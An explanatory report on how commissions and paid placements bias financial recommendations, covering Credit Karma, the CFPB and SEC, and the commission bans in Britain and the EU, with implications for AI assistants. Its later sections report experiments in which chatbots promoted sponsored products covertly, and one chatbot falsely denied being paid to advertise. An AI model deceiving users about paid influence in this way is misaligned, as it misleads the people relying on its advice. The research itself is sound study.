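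The FTC alleged that Credit Karma knew about the problem. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (2022) reports that members had complained, and that the company's training materials prepared staff for questions from "pre-approved" people whose applications had failed. The complaint also discussed A/B testing, in which a company shows different people two versions of a page and keeps the one that produces more sales or clicks. A company that chooses wording only this way can arrive at a misleading claim without anyone deciding to mislead. An AI developer that trained a model on clicks or completed applications would run the same risk across far more sentences.

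Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million, which the FTC planned to send to people who had wasted time on applications. The order also bans the company from misrepresenting a person's chances of approval.

### Steering people without saying anything false

Deception law leaves a gap when a website describes a loan accurately but recommends it because the lender pays more. Suppose a website asks a user a few questions and matches them with a $5,000 loan over three years. Two lenders are suitable. One charges 14% a year and pays the website $100 per borrower, while the other charges 18% and pays $200. If the website recommends the second, the borrower pays about $355 more in interest and the website earns an extra $100.

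In February 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, advised that comparison services and lead generators can break the law by steering people towards the products that pay the business most. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) covers websites, apps and chatbots that help people compare financial products, as well as lead generators, which collect details from would-be borrowers and sell them to lenders.

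It relied on the federal ban on abusive practices, which Congress passed in 2010. One kind of abusive practice takes "unreasonable advantage" of a person's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. A practice can be abusive even if nobody said anything false, and regulators don't need to prove "substantial injury", which they must prove to call a practice unfair.

Whether reliance is reasonable depends partly on what a company claims. The CFPB's examples include promising to match people with the "best" or "right" offers, or to "put consumers first". Reliance can also come from what a tool does, such as asking about someone's needs and then recommending a product. The CFPB mentioned people giving their preferences to a chatbot, which creates the impression that the results will reflect those preferences.

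The circular listed arrangements that could be abusive. In one, a website routinely sends people to whichever lender pays it the most per application. In another, a lender pays only if it receives at least 1,000 applications in 14 days, so on day 13 the website starts steering more people to that lender. Someone who used the site on day 12 might have received better advice. An auditor who tested the site only once could easily miss this.

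The CFPB excluded banner advertisements and other paid material clearly separate from the recommendations. It was also less concerned about companies that accept payment but ignore it when ranking products. If every lender paid the same flat fee, the website would no longer gain by preferring one lender to another, but it would still earn nothing from someone who decided not to borrow.

Companies could reasonably object that people know free comparison sites have to earn money, and that it is unreasonable to rely on one as if it were a personal adviser. The CFPB answered that evidence that users misunderstand these sites helps show that their reliance is reasonable. On that view, a disclosure that most people overlook might not protect the company. This position goes further than the deception cases, and a court might not accept it.

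### Whether the circular still stands

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, lists the circular as withdrawn.

The ban on abusive practices remains in force because Congress passed it and the CFPB can't repeal it. The circular only explained how the agency interpreted the ban, and it created no new duties. State attorneys general can still enforce the ban, as the CFPB acknowledged in the notice, and the FTC can still act against deception.

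In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB wrote that "many" of its past interpretations conflicted with the law, and it criticised one about bank fees in detail. The National Consumer Law Center is therefore slightly too generous when it argues that the notice did not question the content of any of the documents it withdrew. But the CFPB gave no specific objection to the steering circular, so a state prosecutor could still use the circular's reasoning.

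In practice, borrowers have lost a good deal of protection. The CFPB announced that it was cutting its enforcement to what the law strictly requires. It also withdrew a 2022 interpretation of a legal exemption that shields businesses from some of its powers if they only sell time or space for advertising. The interpretation had limited how far digital marketers could use that exemption. OpenAI, which chooses advertisements to suit a conversation, might now find it easier to argue that it only sells space.

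### Loan and card offers inside ChatGPT

Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, has owned Credit Karma since 2020. On November 18, 2025, it announced a partnership with OpenAI that would bring its products into ChatGPT as apps. In a joint press release on Business Wire, the companies promised to help people find the credit card, personal loan or mortgage "that is best for their specific needs".

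Intuit's apps have since launched in ChatGPT. The Credit Karma app is open to US users logged in to ChatGPT's Free, Plus or Pro plans, according to Insightful Accountant's *Intuit’s Financial Intelligence Apps Now Live in ChatGPT*. Intuit advertises help with "finding the right credit card" and recommendations based on users' finances, if they give permission.

Intuit is paying OpenAI more than $100 million over several years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (2025). The companies describe this as payment for using OpenAI's models in Intuit's products, so it isn't a paid placement. But it gives OpenAI a reason to keep Intuit happy, which could affect which app ChatGPT suggests to someone who asks about loans. There is no evidence that OpenAI favours Intuit in this way.

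The second payment comes from lenders. Credit Karma is free to its members and earns most of its money from banks and other lenders, typically when a member takes out a card or loan. It has disclosed on its website that these payments may affect where offers appear. The companies promote the ChatGPT app mainly as a way to find the "best" or "right" product, and their promotional material leaves unclear how much lenders' payments affect the offers there or what users see about those payments.

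The CFPB gave the same two words as examples of claims that invite people to rely on a service. The promise may be accurate if Credit Karma ranks offers by how well they suit the user. If fees also affected the ranking and Credit Karma didn't tell users, the promise would closely resemble LendEDU's promise of objectivity.

The table applies the rules to five ways of presenting an offer. Its entries are inferences, and those in the last column rely on the reasoning of the withdrawn circular.

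| How the offer appears | Deceptive? | Abusive? |
|---|---|---|
| The app calls a loan the "best match", but ranks loans by lenders' fees and doesn't disclose this | Very likely | Likely |
| The app discloses that fees affect the order, but the model leaves this out of its answer | Probably, though the companies may dispute who is responsible | Likely |
| The app states beside the loan that the lender paid for first place | Probably not | Possibly, if users still rely on the app to choose for them |
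| The app ranks loans by total cost but lists only lenders that pay | Only if it implies that it covers the whole market | Less likely, but riskier if it lists very few lenders |
| A clearly labelled advertisement appears below the answer | Probably not | Outside the circular |

An assistant differs most from a website in the second row. LendEDU wrote its own claims, but in ChatGPT the model may rewrite what an app sends it. Credit Karma might describe someone's chance of approval as "good", and the model might then write that they should have no trouble getting the card. That could recreate the "pre-approved" problem even though Credit Karma wrote nothing false. Displaying offers and disclosures in the app's own panel would reduce the risk, although the model could still add a misleading summary underneath.

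It is also unclear whether the ban on abusive practices would apply to OpenAI. Credit Karma probably counts as a provider of financial services because it helps arrange credit. OpenAI could argue that it merely connects the user to an app. That argument would weaken if ChatGPT itself asked about income and debts, compared the loans and recommended one, since the CFPB considered that some comparison tools give financial advice. The FTC's deception rules would apply to OpenAI either way.

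Intuit competes with the loan marketplace LendingTree, which launched a ChatGPT plug-in in August for checking mortgage rates, according to PYMNTS's *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reports that Experian, Synchrony and Klarna are also betting that people will start using assistants to look for credit. Synchrony and Klarna lend money themselves, so they have a stronger reason than a marketplace to recommend their own products. Someone who asks Klarna's app how to pay for a laptop should expect to hear about Klarna, but that may be less obvious if ChatGPT picks the app.

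Regulators would also find an app harder to investigate than LendEDU, which showed its rankings on a public page. Credit Karma is introducing a conversational assistant that uses each member's financial details and adapts its results during the conversation, according to Credit Karma's *Less Debt, More Clarity, and a Plan for Your Paycheck*. Two people who ask the same question may be shown different loans for good reasons. To find out whether fees had affected an offer in ChatGPT, an investigator would probably need the ranking rules and lenders' contracts from Credit Karma, and the full conversation from OpenAI.

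## Commissions in financial advice

Americans have more legal protection when they ask for advice on investing than when they ask where to get a small loan. People paid to advise on securities, such as shares, bonds and investment funds, can owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and US courts have enforced that duty for decades. Britain went further in 2013 and banned most commissions on investment advice.

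### An adviser that profited from its own tips

The leading U.S. decision is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). Capital Gains published a monthly investment report for about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment, then sold them at a profit after the price rose within a few days. It did not tell its subscribers about this practice, which traders call scalping.

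The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, asked for an order requiring Capital Gains to disclose the practice. Two lower courts refused, because the SEC had not shown that Capital Gains meant to injure its subscribers or that any of them had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed their decisions.

Congress had passed the Investment Advisers Act in 1940 after a study in which advisers warned that a financial interest could affect their advice without their noticing. The Court concluded that Congress wanted to eliminate, or at least expose, any conflict of interest that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". Requiring proof of a bad motive would defeat that purpose, since courts can't reliably separate a person's motives.

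The Court also treated the adviser as a fiduciary. Judges had long required fiduciaries to disclose all the important facts, even where an ordinary seller could stay silent. The SEC was asking only for disclosure, a milder remedy than damages or a criminal penalty. A company that trades on its own recommendations has a reason to choose shares that will rise quickly over shares that will grow for years, and its clients need to know about that trading to judge the advice.

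This reasoning suits AI models because it would be very hard to prove that a model intended to favour a sponsor. In the Mount Sinai experiment, most of the models' explanations did not mention the drug advertisement they had just read. Under the Court's approach, the payment and its potential to influence the advice would be enough to require disclosure.

An older case the Court relied on, *Ridgely v. Keene* (1909), is even closer to a paid recommendation in an AI answer. The publisher of an investment newsletter secretly took money to persuade subscribers to buy a particular share. He argued that he honestly believed they would profit, but the New York court called his belief "wholly immaterial" and the arrangement "a palpable fraud".

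### Whether an AI answer is a publication

The 1940 Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far that exclusion reaches.

Christopher Lowe had convictions for offences that included taking a client's money, and the SEC had revoked his company's registration as an adviser. He kept publishing newsletters that told subscribers which shares to buy and sell. The Supreme Court ruled that he could continue because the newsletters gave everyone the same advice, were meant to appear on a regular schedule, and were "completely disinterested". The Court said the Investment Advisers Act was aimed at people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns".

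Lowe's newsletter had also advertised a telephone hotline. A lower court had barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not challenge that part of the order. An AI assistant has features of both the newsletter and the hotline.

An AI company could reasonably argue that it qualifies for the exclusion. It offers the same model to the whole public, and it doesn't hold its users' money or trade for them. The Court read the exclusion broadly because the Constitution protects free speech, and it compared an opinion about a share to a review of a loudspeaker. Some tailoring is also allowed. In August 2024, a federal court in New York dismissed a lawsuit by subscribers who accused the investment website Seeking Alpha of acting as an unregistered adviser. Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha* says the court looked past "surface-level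 customization" to ask whether the advice was truly personal. According to Greenberg Traurig's *No Need for Seeking Alpha to Seek Registration*, the court also accepted that a publication can be "regular" even if it updates in response to breaking news.

The case against the exclusion is stronger once a user gives personal details. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are 58, have $50,000 in savings and plan to retire at 65, and the assistant names a fund. The answer depends on what they said, only they see it, and they can ask follow-up questions. This is much closer to calling the hotline than to reading the newsletter. Three justices in *Lowe*, led by Byron White, thought that Lowe was an adviser under the Act but that the Constitution protected his newsletters. White's reasoning depended on whether a speaker claims to exercise judgment for a particular person whose circumstances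 they know. An assistant with saved notes about a user's income and debts might well fit that description.

Accepting payment for recommendations would weaken the company's position further. The majority in *Lowe* explained that a "bona fide" publication contains disinterested commentary rather than promotional material from a "tout". It would be hard to argue that a recommendation meets that standard if a fund company paid for it. Labelled advertisements beside the answer should matter less, since newspapers have long carried them.

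White saw a practical problem with this test. The SEC would need to know a publisher's financial interests to find out whether the publisher is disinterested, but it can't order publishers to disclose those interests until it knows they are advisers. The same problem would arise with an AI company whose commissions are confidential.

The Act covers only those in the business of advising on securities "for compensation", so OpenAI could also argue that it sells a general tool. But the SEC has long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, which might cover subscriptions or advertising revenue. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to general assistants. Under the reasoning in *Lowe*, the Act probably covers a paid recommendation based on one user's finances, but not a general explanation of index funds. Secret payments could still be illegal where the Act does not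 apply, because the Court noted that other fraud laws still apply to publishers.

### Advisers, brokers and everyone else

American investors may deal with a registered investment adviser, who is paid for advice, or with a broker, who buys and sells securities for customers and often earns a commission. *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* explains that brokers' advice was traditionally incidental to their sales, but many now offer services that overlap with those of advisers.

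Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, has applied to brokers since June 2020. The table compares brokers' duties with those of advisers, and with the position of a company that is neither a broker nor an adviser.

| | Investment adviser | Broker | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Fiduciary duty of care and loyalty | Act in the customer's best interest, without putting the broker's own interest first | No special duty; must not deceive |
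| When it applies | Throughout the relationship, within its agreed scope | When recommending a security, account or investment strategy to a retail customer | Whenever it deals with the public |
| Commissions | Allowed with full disclosure and informed consent | Allowed with disclosure, but the firm must limit the incentives of individual staff and end sales contests for specific securities within a limited period | Allowed, though hiding them may be deceptive |
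| Watching the investment afterwards | Usually required in a continuing relationship | Not required unless agreed | Not required |

Suppose a broker can offer two nearly identical funds and earns $1,500 from one and $200 from the other. Regulation Best Interest doesn't forbid the higher commission, but it can't be the broker's reason for recommending the first fund. Disclosing the $1,500 to the customer may permit the conflict to exist, but the recommendation still has to be good for the customer. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said in 2023 that under the existing rules brokers and advisers "cannot address these conflicts of interest through disclosure alone", as the Jim Hamilton Blog (2023) reported.

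These duties have gaps that matter for AI. Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations, so an app that lets people choose their own shares may not be covered, even if its design encourages frequent trading. Neither duty covers payday loans or credit cards, which aren't securities, so the person who needs $500 must rely on the rules about deception and steering that apply to comparison sites.

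### The SEC's plan for technology that favours the firm

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that came closer than any other US proposal to regulating conflicts of interest inside an AI system. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, explicitly including large language models, even those a firm licenses from others.

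The rule would have applied to all brokers, and to advisers that had registered with the SEC or should have. When one of them used such technology to deal with investors, it would have had to:

1. Test the technology before using it, and periodically afterwards, to see whether it took the firm's own interests into account.
2. Decide whether this put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests.
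3. If so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. A firm would also have needed written procedures, a review at least once a year, and records of its tests and any changes. It could still have used technology designed to attract new customers, because the proposal exempted conflicts that exist only because a firm wants to open new accounts.

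The SEC cited its 2022 settlement with three Charles Schwab companies, which paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. Schwab advertised an automated investment service with no advisory fee. According to the SEC, the service kept a fixed share of each customer's money in cash, at levels that guaranteed revenue for a Schwab affiliate. Cash tends to earn less than shares when markets rise, so customers could pay for the advice through lower returns. They could not have detected the conflict from any individual answer or recommendation, because Schwab had built it into the service's design.

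The proposal also covered unintentional conflicts. In one of the SEC's examples, a firm's software uses current, lower costs for the firm's own investments but outdated, higher costs for identical investments from its rivals, and this data error leads it to favour the firm's products. An AI assistant could make the same mistake if it received current prices from paying partners and older prices from everyone else.

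Commissioner Hester Peirce made the fullest case against the rule in *Through the Looking Glass* (2023). She objected that its definition was broad enough to cover spreadsheets and mathematical formulas, and the SEC had confirmed that some spreadsheets would count. She also thought that by rejecting disclosure, the SEC treated investors as unable to think for themselves, and that existing duties already let it pursue firms that abused their customers' trust.

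Peirce's practical objections are harder to answer. The SEC accepted that a single conflicted factor among thousands might change a system's results, and she asked how a firm could ever know it had tested enough. She also doubted the SEC's estimate that complex technology would require 350 hours of work at first and 175 hours a year afterwards. Large firms could manage this work, but small ones might give up useful tools.

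Another commissioner, Uyeda (2023), argued that recent rules had already dealt thoroughly with brokers' and advisers' conflicts. Robinhood, which critics accuse of encouraging frequent trading through its app, told the SEC in 2021 that investors can handle conflicts if firms disclose them properly. But the campaign group Better Markets argued in *SEC's Predictive Data Analytics Rule Will Help Eliminate Conflicts Of Interest* (2024) that firms were using customers' data to send them prompts that kept them trading.

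The critics were right that the definition was too broad. A narrower rule could have covered only systems that have information about what the firm earns from each product or were trained on the firm's revenue. It would have excluded most spreadsheets but still covered the kind of training that Zhao and colleagues proposed for advertising in AI answers. Firms can also partly answer Peirce's question about testing. They can't check every factor in a model, but they can test it with and without information about their own revenue.

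The SEC formally withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) stated that the agency did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group that had complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", welcomed the decision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

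The rule would not have applied to most questions people ask ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI is not a broker, so the rule would have covered it only if it had to register as an investment adviser, which depends on *Lowe*. But a broker that offered customers a chatbot built on OpenAI's model would have had to test the chatbot.

### What advisers recommend when commissions are at stake

Much of the debate over these rules turns on whether commissions actually change advice. In 2008, researchers sent trained actors to financial advisers in the Boston area to find out. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, report on 284 of these visits. The actors posed as ordinary customers, and each described one of four existing portfolios:

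- Investments concentrated in an area that had recently done well, which is a common mistake known as chasing returns.
- A large holding in the shares of one company, the customer's employer.
- A well-diversified set of index funds, which follow the whole market and charge very low fees.
- Cash, as a comparison.

The advisers earned money mainly when customers bought or traded something. Customers who chase returns trade often, so an adviser gains by encouraging that mistake. An adviser has little to sell a customer who already has a good, cheap portfolio of index funds.

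The advisers tended to act in line with their incentives. They often encouraged customers to chase returns, and they pushed actively managed funds even to customers who held index funds. Managers choose the investments in an active fund and charge more for doing so. The advisers suggested active funds in about half of all visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten. On $100,000, a fund that charges 1% a year costs $900 more each year than one that charges 0.1%.

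The pattern across the portfolios is good evidence that advisers tended to recommend what paid them. It doesn't show how much commissions contributed, because the researchers did not randomly assign advisers to different kinds of pay. The visits also took place in one city during a financial crisis, and the actors never invested any money, so an adviser might have given different advice at a later meeting. Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012) suggests that the problem goes beyond dishonest individuals, because an adviser who lives on sales can hardly give the best advice if that advice is simple and nearly free.

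Egan's study of brokers avoids the difficulty of deciding which product is better. It covers one-year reverse convertible bonds sold to ordinary Americans between 2008 and 2012. These bonds pay a high fixed rate of interest, but if the price of a particular share falls far enough, the issuer can repay the investor in those shares instead of cash. The issuing bank also makes a payment to the broker, which Alpha Architect (2020) calls a "kick-back".

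Banks sometimes sold two versions of the same product at the same time, identical except for their price. In an invented example, two bonds from the same bank depend on the same share in the same way, but one pays 10% and the other 9%. Economists call the 9% bond a dominated product because nobody who saw both would choose it.

Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, found that people bought more of the worse bonds than of the better ones. Brokers earned a fee 1.12 percentage points higher for selling the worse bonds, or $112 more on a $10,000 investment. The final version, *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), reports that the fee on the worse bond was typically twice as high. Egan explains the sales with a model in which investors find it hard to shop around and brokers decide which bonds they see. Searching is a problem even when brokers are neutral, but it becomes much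 worse when they earn more by showing the worse bond.

This is strong evidence because differences in quality can't explain the choice. But it isn't an experiment, and some customers may have used a broker that offered only the worse bond, so the figures may partly reflect which bonds each firm sold. Reverse convertibles are also unusually complicated, and people would probably notice a bad deal on a savings account more easily. Both studies predate Regulation Best Interest.

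Egan's method would work well for testing an AI assistant, and the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues was similar. If two products differ only in cost and commission, an auditor can tell which answer is right without a panel of experts.

Evidence from India suggests that regulating the commission on one product can shift the problem to others. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents. The agents mostly recommended products that paid high commissions, even when a cheaper alternative was clearly better. When the government made agents disclose their commissions on one type of policy, they recommended it less often and switched to policies whose commissions they could still hide.

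Financial incentives may not explain all bad advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined the personal investments of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers. Many chased returns and bought expensive active funds with their own money, and continued to do so after leaving the industry, so they apparently believed their own advice. Removing commissions would not have corrected those beliefs, though commissions may have influenced what the advisers learned or who stayed in the job. AI models present a similar problem because they learn from a lot of financial writing by people who were selling something.

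The total cost of conflicts is much less certain than these studies might suggest. ideas42's *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry* puts it at $17 billion a year in the United States. That figure matches a 2015 estimate by White House economists, who assumed that conflicted advice lowered returns by one percentage point on about $1.7 trillion of retirement savings. The one-point loss comes from combining studies of different products and periods, and the industry disputed it.

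### Commission bans in Britain and Europe

Britain's financial regulator decided that disclosure had not worked. Its Retail Distribution Review rules, which took effect on December 31, 2012, banned advisers from accepting commission from the makers of the investments they recommended to the public. Advisers had to agree a fee with the client instead. The regulator also required better qualifications and made advisers state whether they were independent or offered only a restricted range.

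Clients could still pay the fee out of their investment instead of separately, but they agreed the amount with the adviser, and it no longer depended on which company's product they bought. The ban did not cover mortgages or most life insurance sold purely for protection, and advisers could keep receiving some commission on investments they had sold before it.

An adviser paid by the client can still have a conflict of interest. Many British advisers charge a percentage of the money they look after, so they earn more if a client invests a lump sum than if the client uses it to pay off a mortgage. The SEC describes the same conflict among American advisers who encourage people to move money out of workplace pension plans. Companies that recommend their own funds also profit when clients choose those funds.

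The European Union's limits are weaker. Since January 2018, its MiFID II directive has banned commissions for advisers who call themselves independent and for managers who invest on a client's behalf. Other advisers may accept commissions if the payment improves the quality of the service, does not stop the adviser from acting in the client's best interests, and is disclosed. In practice, a bank can still earn commission from the funds it recommends as long as it doesn't claim to be independent.

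The European Commission considered a full ban on commissions in 2023 but backed down after banks and several governments argued that people would not pay fees for advice. In December 2025, EU negotiators reached a compromise that kept commissions but tightened the test for allowing them. Member states can set stricter rules, and the Netherlands has had its own ban for more than a decade.

The table shows how these rules would probably treat an AI company that recommended an investment fund to a particular user and took money from the fund's maker. Its entries are inferences made on the assumption that the company counts as a regulated adviser.

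| | Paid recommendation in the answer | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible | Disclosure, and the advice must still serve the user |
| European Union | Possible only if the company does not claim to be independent | The payment must improve the service |
| Britain | Banned | None; the user would have to pay for the advice |

Recommending a particular investment is a regulated activity in Britain, and so is promoting one, with some exceptions. An AI company without authorisation could therefore break the law simply by selling such a recommendation.

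### What happened after the British ban

The best early evidence on the ban is a 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. It found that advisers were selling fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or none, as one would expect if commissions had influenced their recommendations. It also found that product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions.

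The ban made the price of advice easier to see but didn't make advice cheap, and some people may have paid more. The FCA's 2020 evaluation reported an average initial charge of 2.4% of the money invested. After that, clients paid an average of about 1.9% a year, which covered the adviser's continuing charge of 0.8% and the costs of the investments.

The main concern was that people with small savings would lose access to advice. For example, an adviser who spends five hours on a new client and charges £150 an hour would bill £750, which is 7.5% of £10,000 in savings but only 0.15% of £500,000. Under the old system, a 3% commission would have brought in £300 from the client with £10,000, and the adviser could have covered the shortfall with commissions from richer clients. Clients also tended to regard commission-funded advice as free.

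Some evidence supports this concern. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, and the number working for banks, which had served many people of modest means, nearly halved. A government and FCA review in 2016 reported that the share of advice firms asking clients to have more than £100,000 to invest had risen from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015.

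Besides the commission ban, new exams led some advisers to retire, and costly mis-selling scandals led several banks to stop giving advice. Europe Economics initially found little evidence that people willing to pay for advice couldn't get it. It is also unclear how much some savers lost, because some of the advice that disappeared was a sales pitch for expensive products.

In the FCA's 2024 survey, only about 9% of UK adults had taken regulated advice on investments or pensions in the past year. The regulator's main response is targeted support, which authorised firms have been able to offer since April 2026. It lets a firm suggest a course of action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as those with a lot of cash and no expensive debts, without studying each person's finances in full. The FCA expected this to help millions of people who would never pay for an adviser.

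Targeted support falls between general and personal advice, as do many AI answers. Many firms are likely to offer it free and recover the cost elsewhere, for example from charges on their own investment products. This may bring back some of the conflict of interest that commissions created, and the FCA will have to watch whether firms suggest investing when repaying a debt would be better.

Britain's experience gives some support to OpenAI's argument that advertising helps people who can't pay. When commissions ended, richer clients could pay a fee, but many others went without advice. However, a human adviser's five hours of work for each new client are expensive, while one more answer from a model costs very little. An AI assistant would therefore need far less revenue from each user to serve people with small savings, which makes it easier to do without commissions on investments.

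### Regulators on AI assistants

Regulators have said a good deal about AI and financial advice since 2025, but they have mostly applied existing rules to the firms they already supervise. In Britain, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in 2026 that "technology is moving much faster than many regulatory paradigms" and that "legislation will never keep up", according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. Sheldon Mills has reviewed AI in retail finance for the FCA, and the lawyer Jonathan Herbst interpreted Mills as proposing no immediate crackdown and leaving policymakers to decide the boundary between guidance and regulated advice.

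In March 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, warned people that publicly available AI tools can give wrong or outdated information and should not be the only basis for an investment decision. The advice is sensible, but it leaves users to protect themselves.

In the United States, the SEC has become more interested in encouraging AI than in removing the conflicts of interest it creates. At an SEC meeting on AI in March 2025, Peirce (2025) asked how to avoid "overreacting to the most egregious cases" of misuse. That August, the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, created an AI task force to "remove barriers to progress". Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* says the agency now checks whether firms have proper procedures for monitoring AI, whereas its 2023 proposal would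 have made them eliminate conflicts. The law firm represents investors in lawsuits, so it has an interest in stricter rules, but its description fits the proposal's withdrawal.

The SEC may also welcome AI that talks to investors. In February 2026, the head of its investment management division suggested that funds and advisers could one day use AI agents to explain fund documents to the public (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats*). This could help, because few people read those documents. But an agent paid for by a fund company might explain the fund's past returns at length and its fees briefly.

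In its annual oversight report in December 2025, FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, warned brokers that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what a user had authorised. Brokers remain responsible for what such tools tell their customers.

None of this settles who is responsible when a general assistant gives the advice. The MIT economist Andrew Lo argues that AI advice "has no teeth", according to International Business Times UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. A human adviser who gives bad advice can face a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of their licence. An AI company can also face lawsuits and fines. But unless it counts as an adviser or broker, it has no licence to lose, and the user would have to prove a breach of more general law, without knowing whether anyone had paid for the answer.

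## Whether people notice advertisements and allow for them

US law often lets an adviser keep a commission after disclosing it, and search companies may sell places in their results if they label them. But a label protects readers only if they see it, understand that payment may have shaped the advice, and correct for it by about the right amount. In recent experiments, about half of users did not notice a small label in a chatbot. Larger labels and warnings were easier to notice, but people often followed the paid recommendations anyway.

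### A chatbot that worked products into its answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that wrote advertisements into its replies. They first reported the study as *GenAI Advertising* and published it in 2025 as *Ads That Talk Back*. Their 179 American participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. The researchers randomly gave them a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both now old models, so there were six groups of about 30 people.

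Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation. In the groups that saw advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy.

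The label was a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. About half of the people shown it didn't notice it, and no more than four clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to remove them. One person asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained that it had lied.

People who used GPT-4o rated its answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources, which may partly explain the higher ratings. Labelling the advertisements lowered GPT-4o's ratings on every measure, though people still found the labelled answers more helpful and credible than those without advertisements. When the researchers asked directly about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive.

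The groups were small, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was even slightly relevant. A commercial chatbot might advertise less often, which would annoy people less but make the advertisements harder to spot. Because the study mostly measured opinions, it is better evidence that people miss a small label than of how advertising changes their decisions.

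### Which books people chose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

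| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in search results, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot that described all books neutrally, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it, no label | 40.7% | 9.5% |

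The detection score is an average across participants. Each person's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The average probably understates how many people saw the labels, since someone could read "Sponsored", still think the chatbot was fair, and score zero.

What the chatbot wrote had a large effect, similar for all five models, while being listed first made little difference. These results support keeping advertisements out of the answer, as OpenAI (2026) promises to do in ChatGPT.

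The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. But the margin of error also includes a fall of about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, which slightly weakens the comparison.

Afterwards, people could swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and why, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

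The people who kept a sponsored book may have lost nothing, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and those books were as good as the others on average. Loans from lenders that pay for recommendations may cost more, so a similar shift towards sponsored loans could be much more harmful.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A more informative disclosure worked better in an experiment on politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone used the same chatbot, but they randomly varied what people learned about it.

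| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

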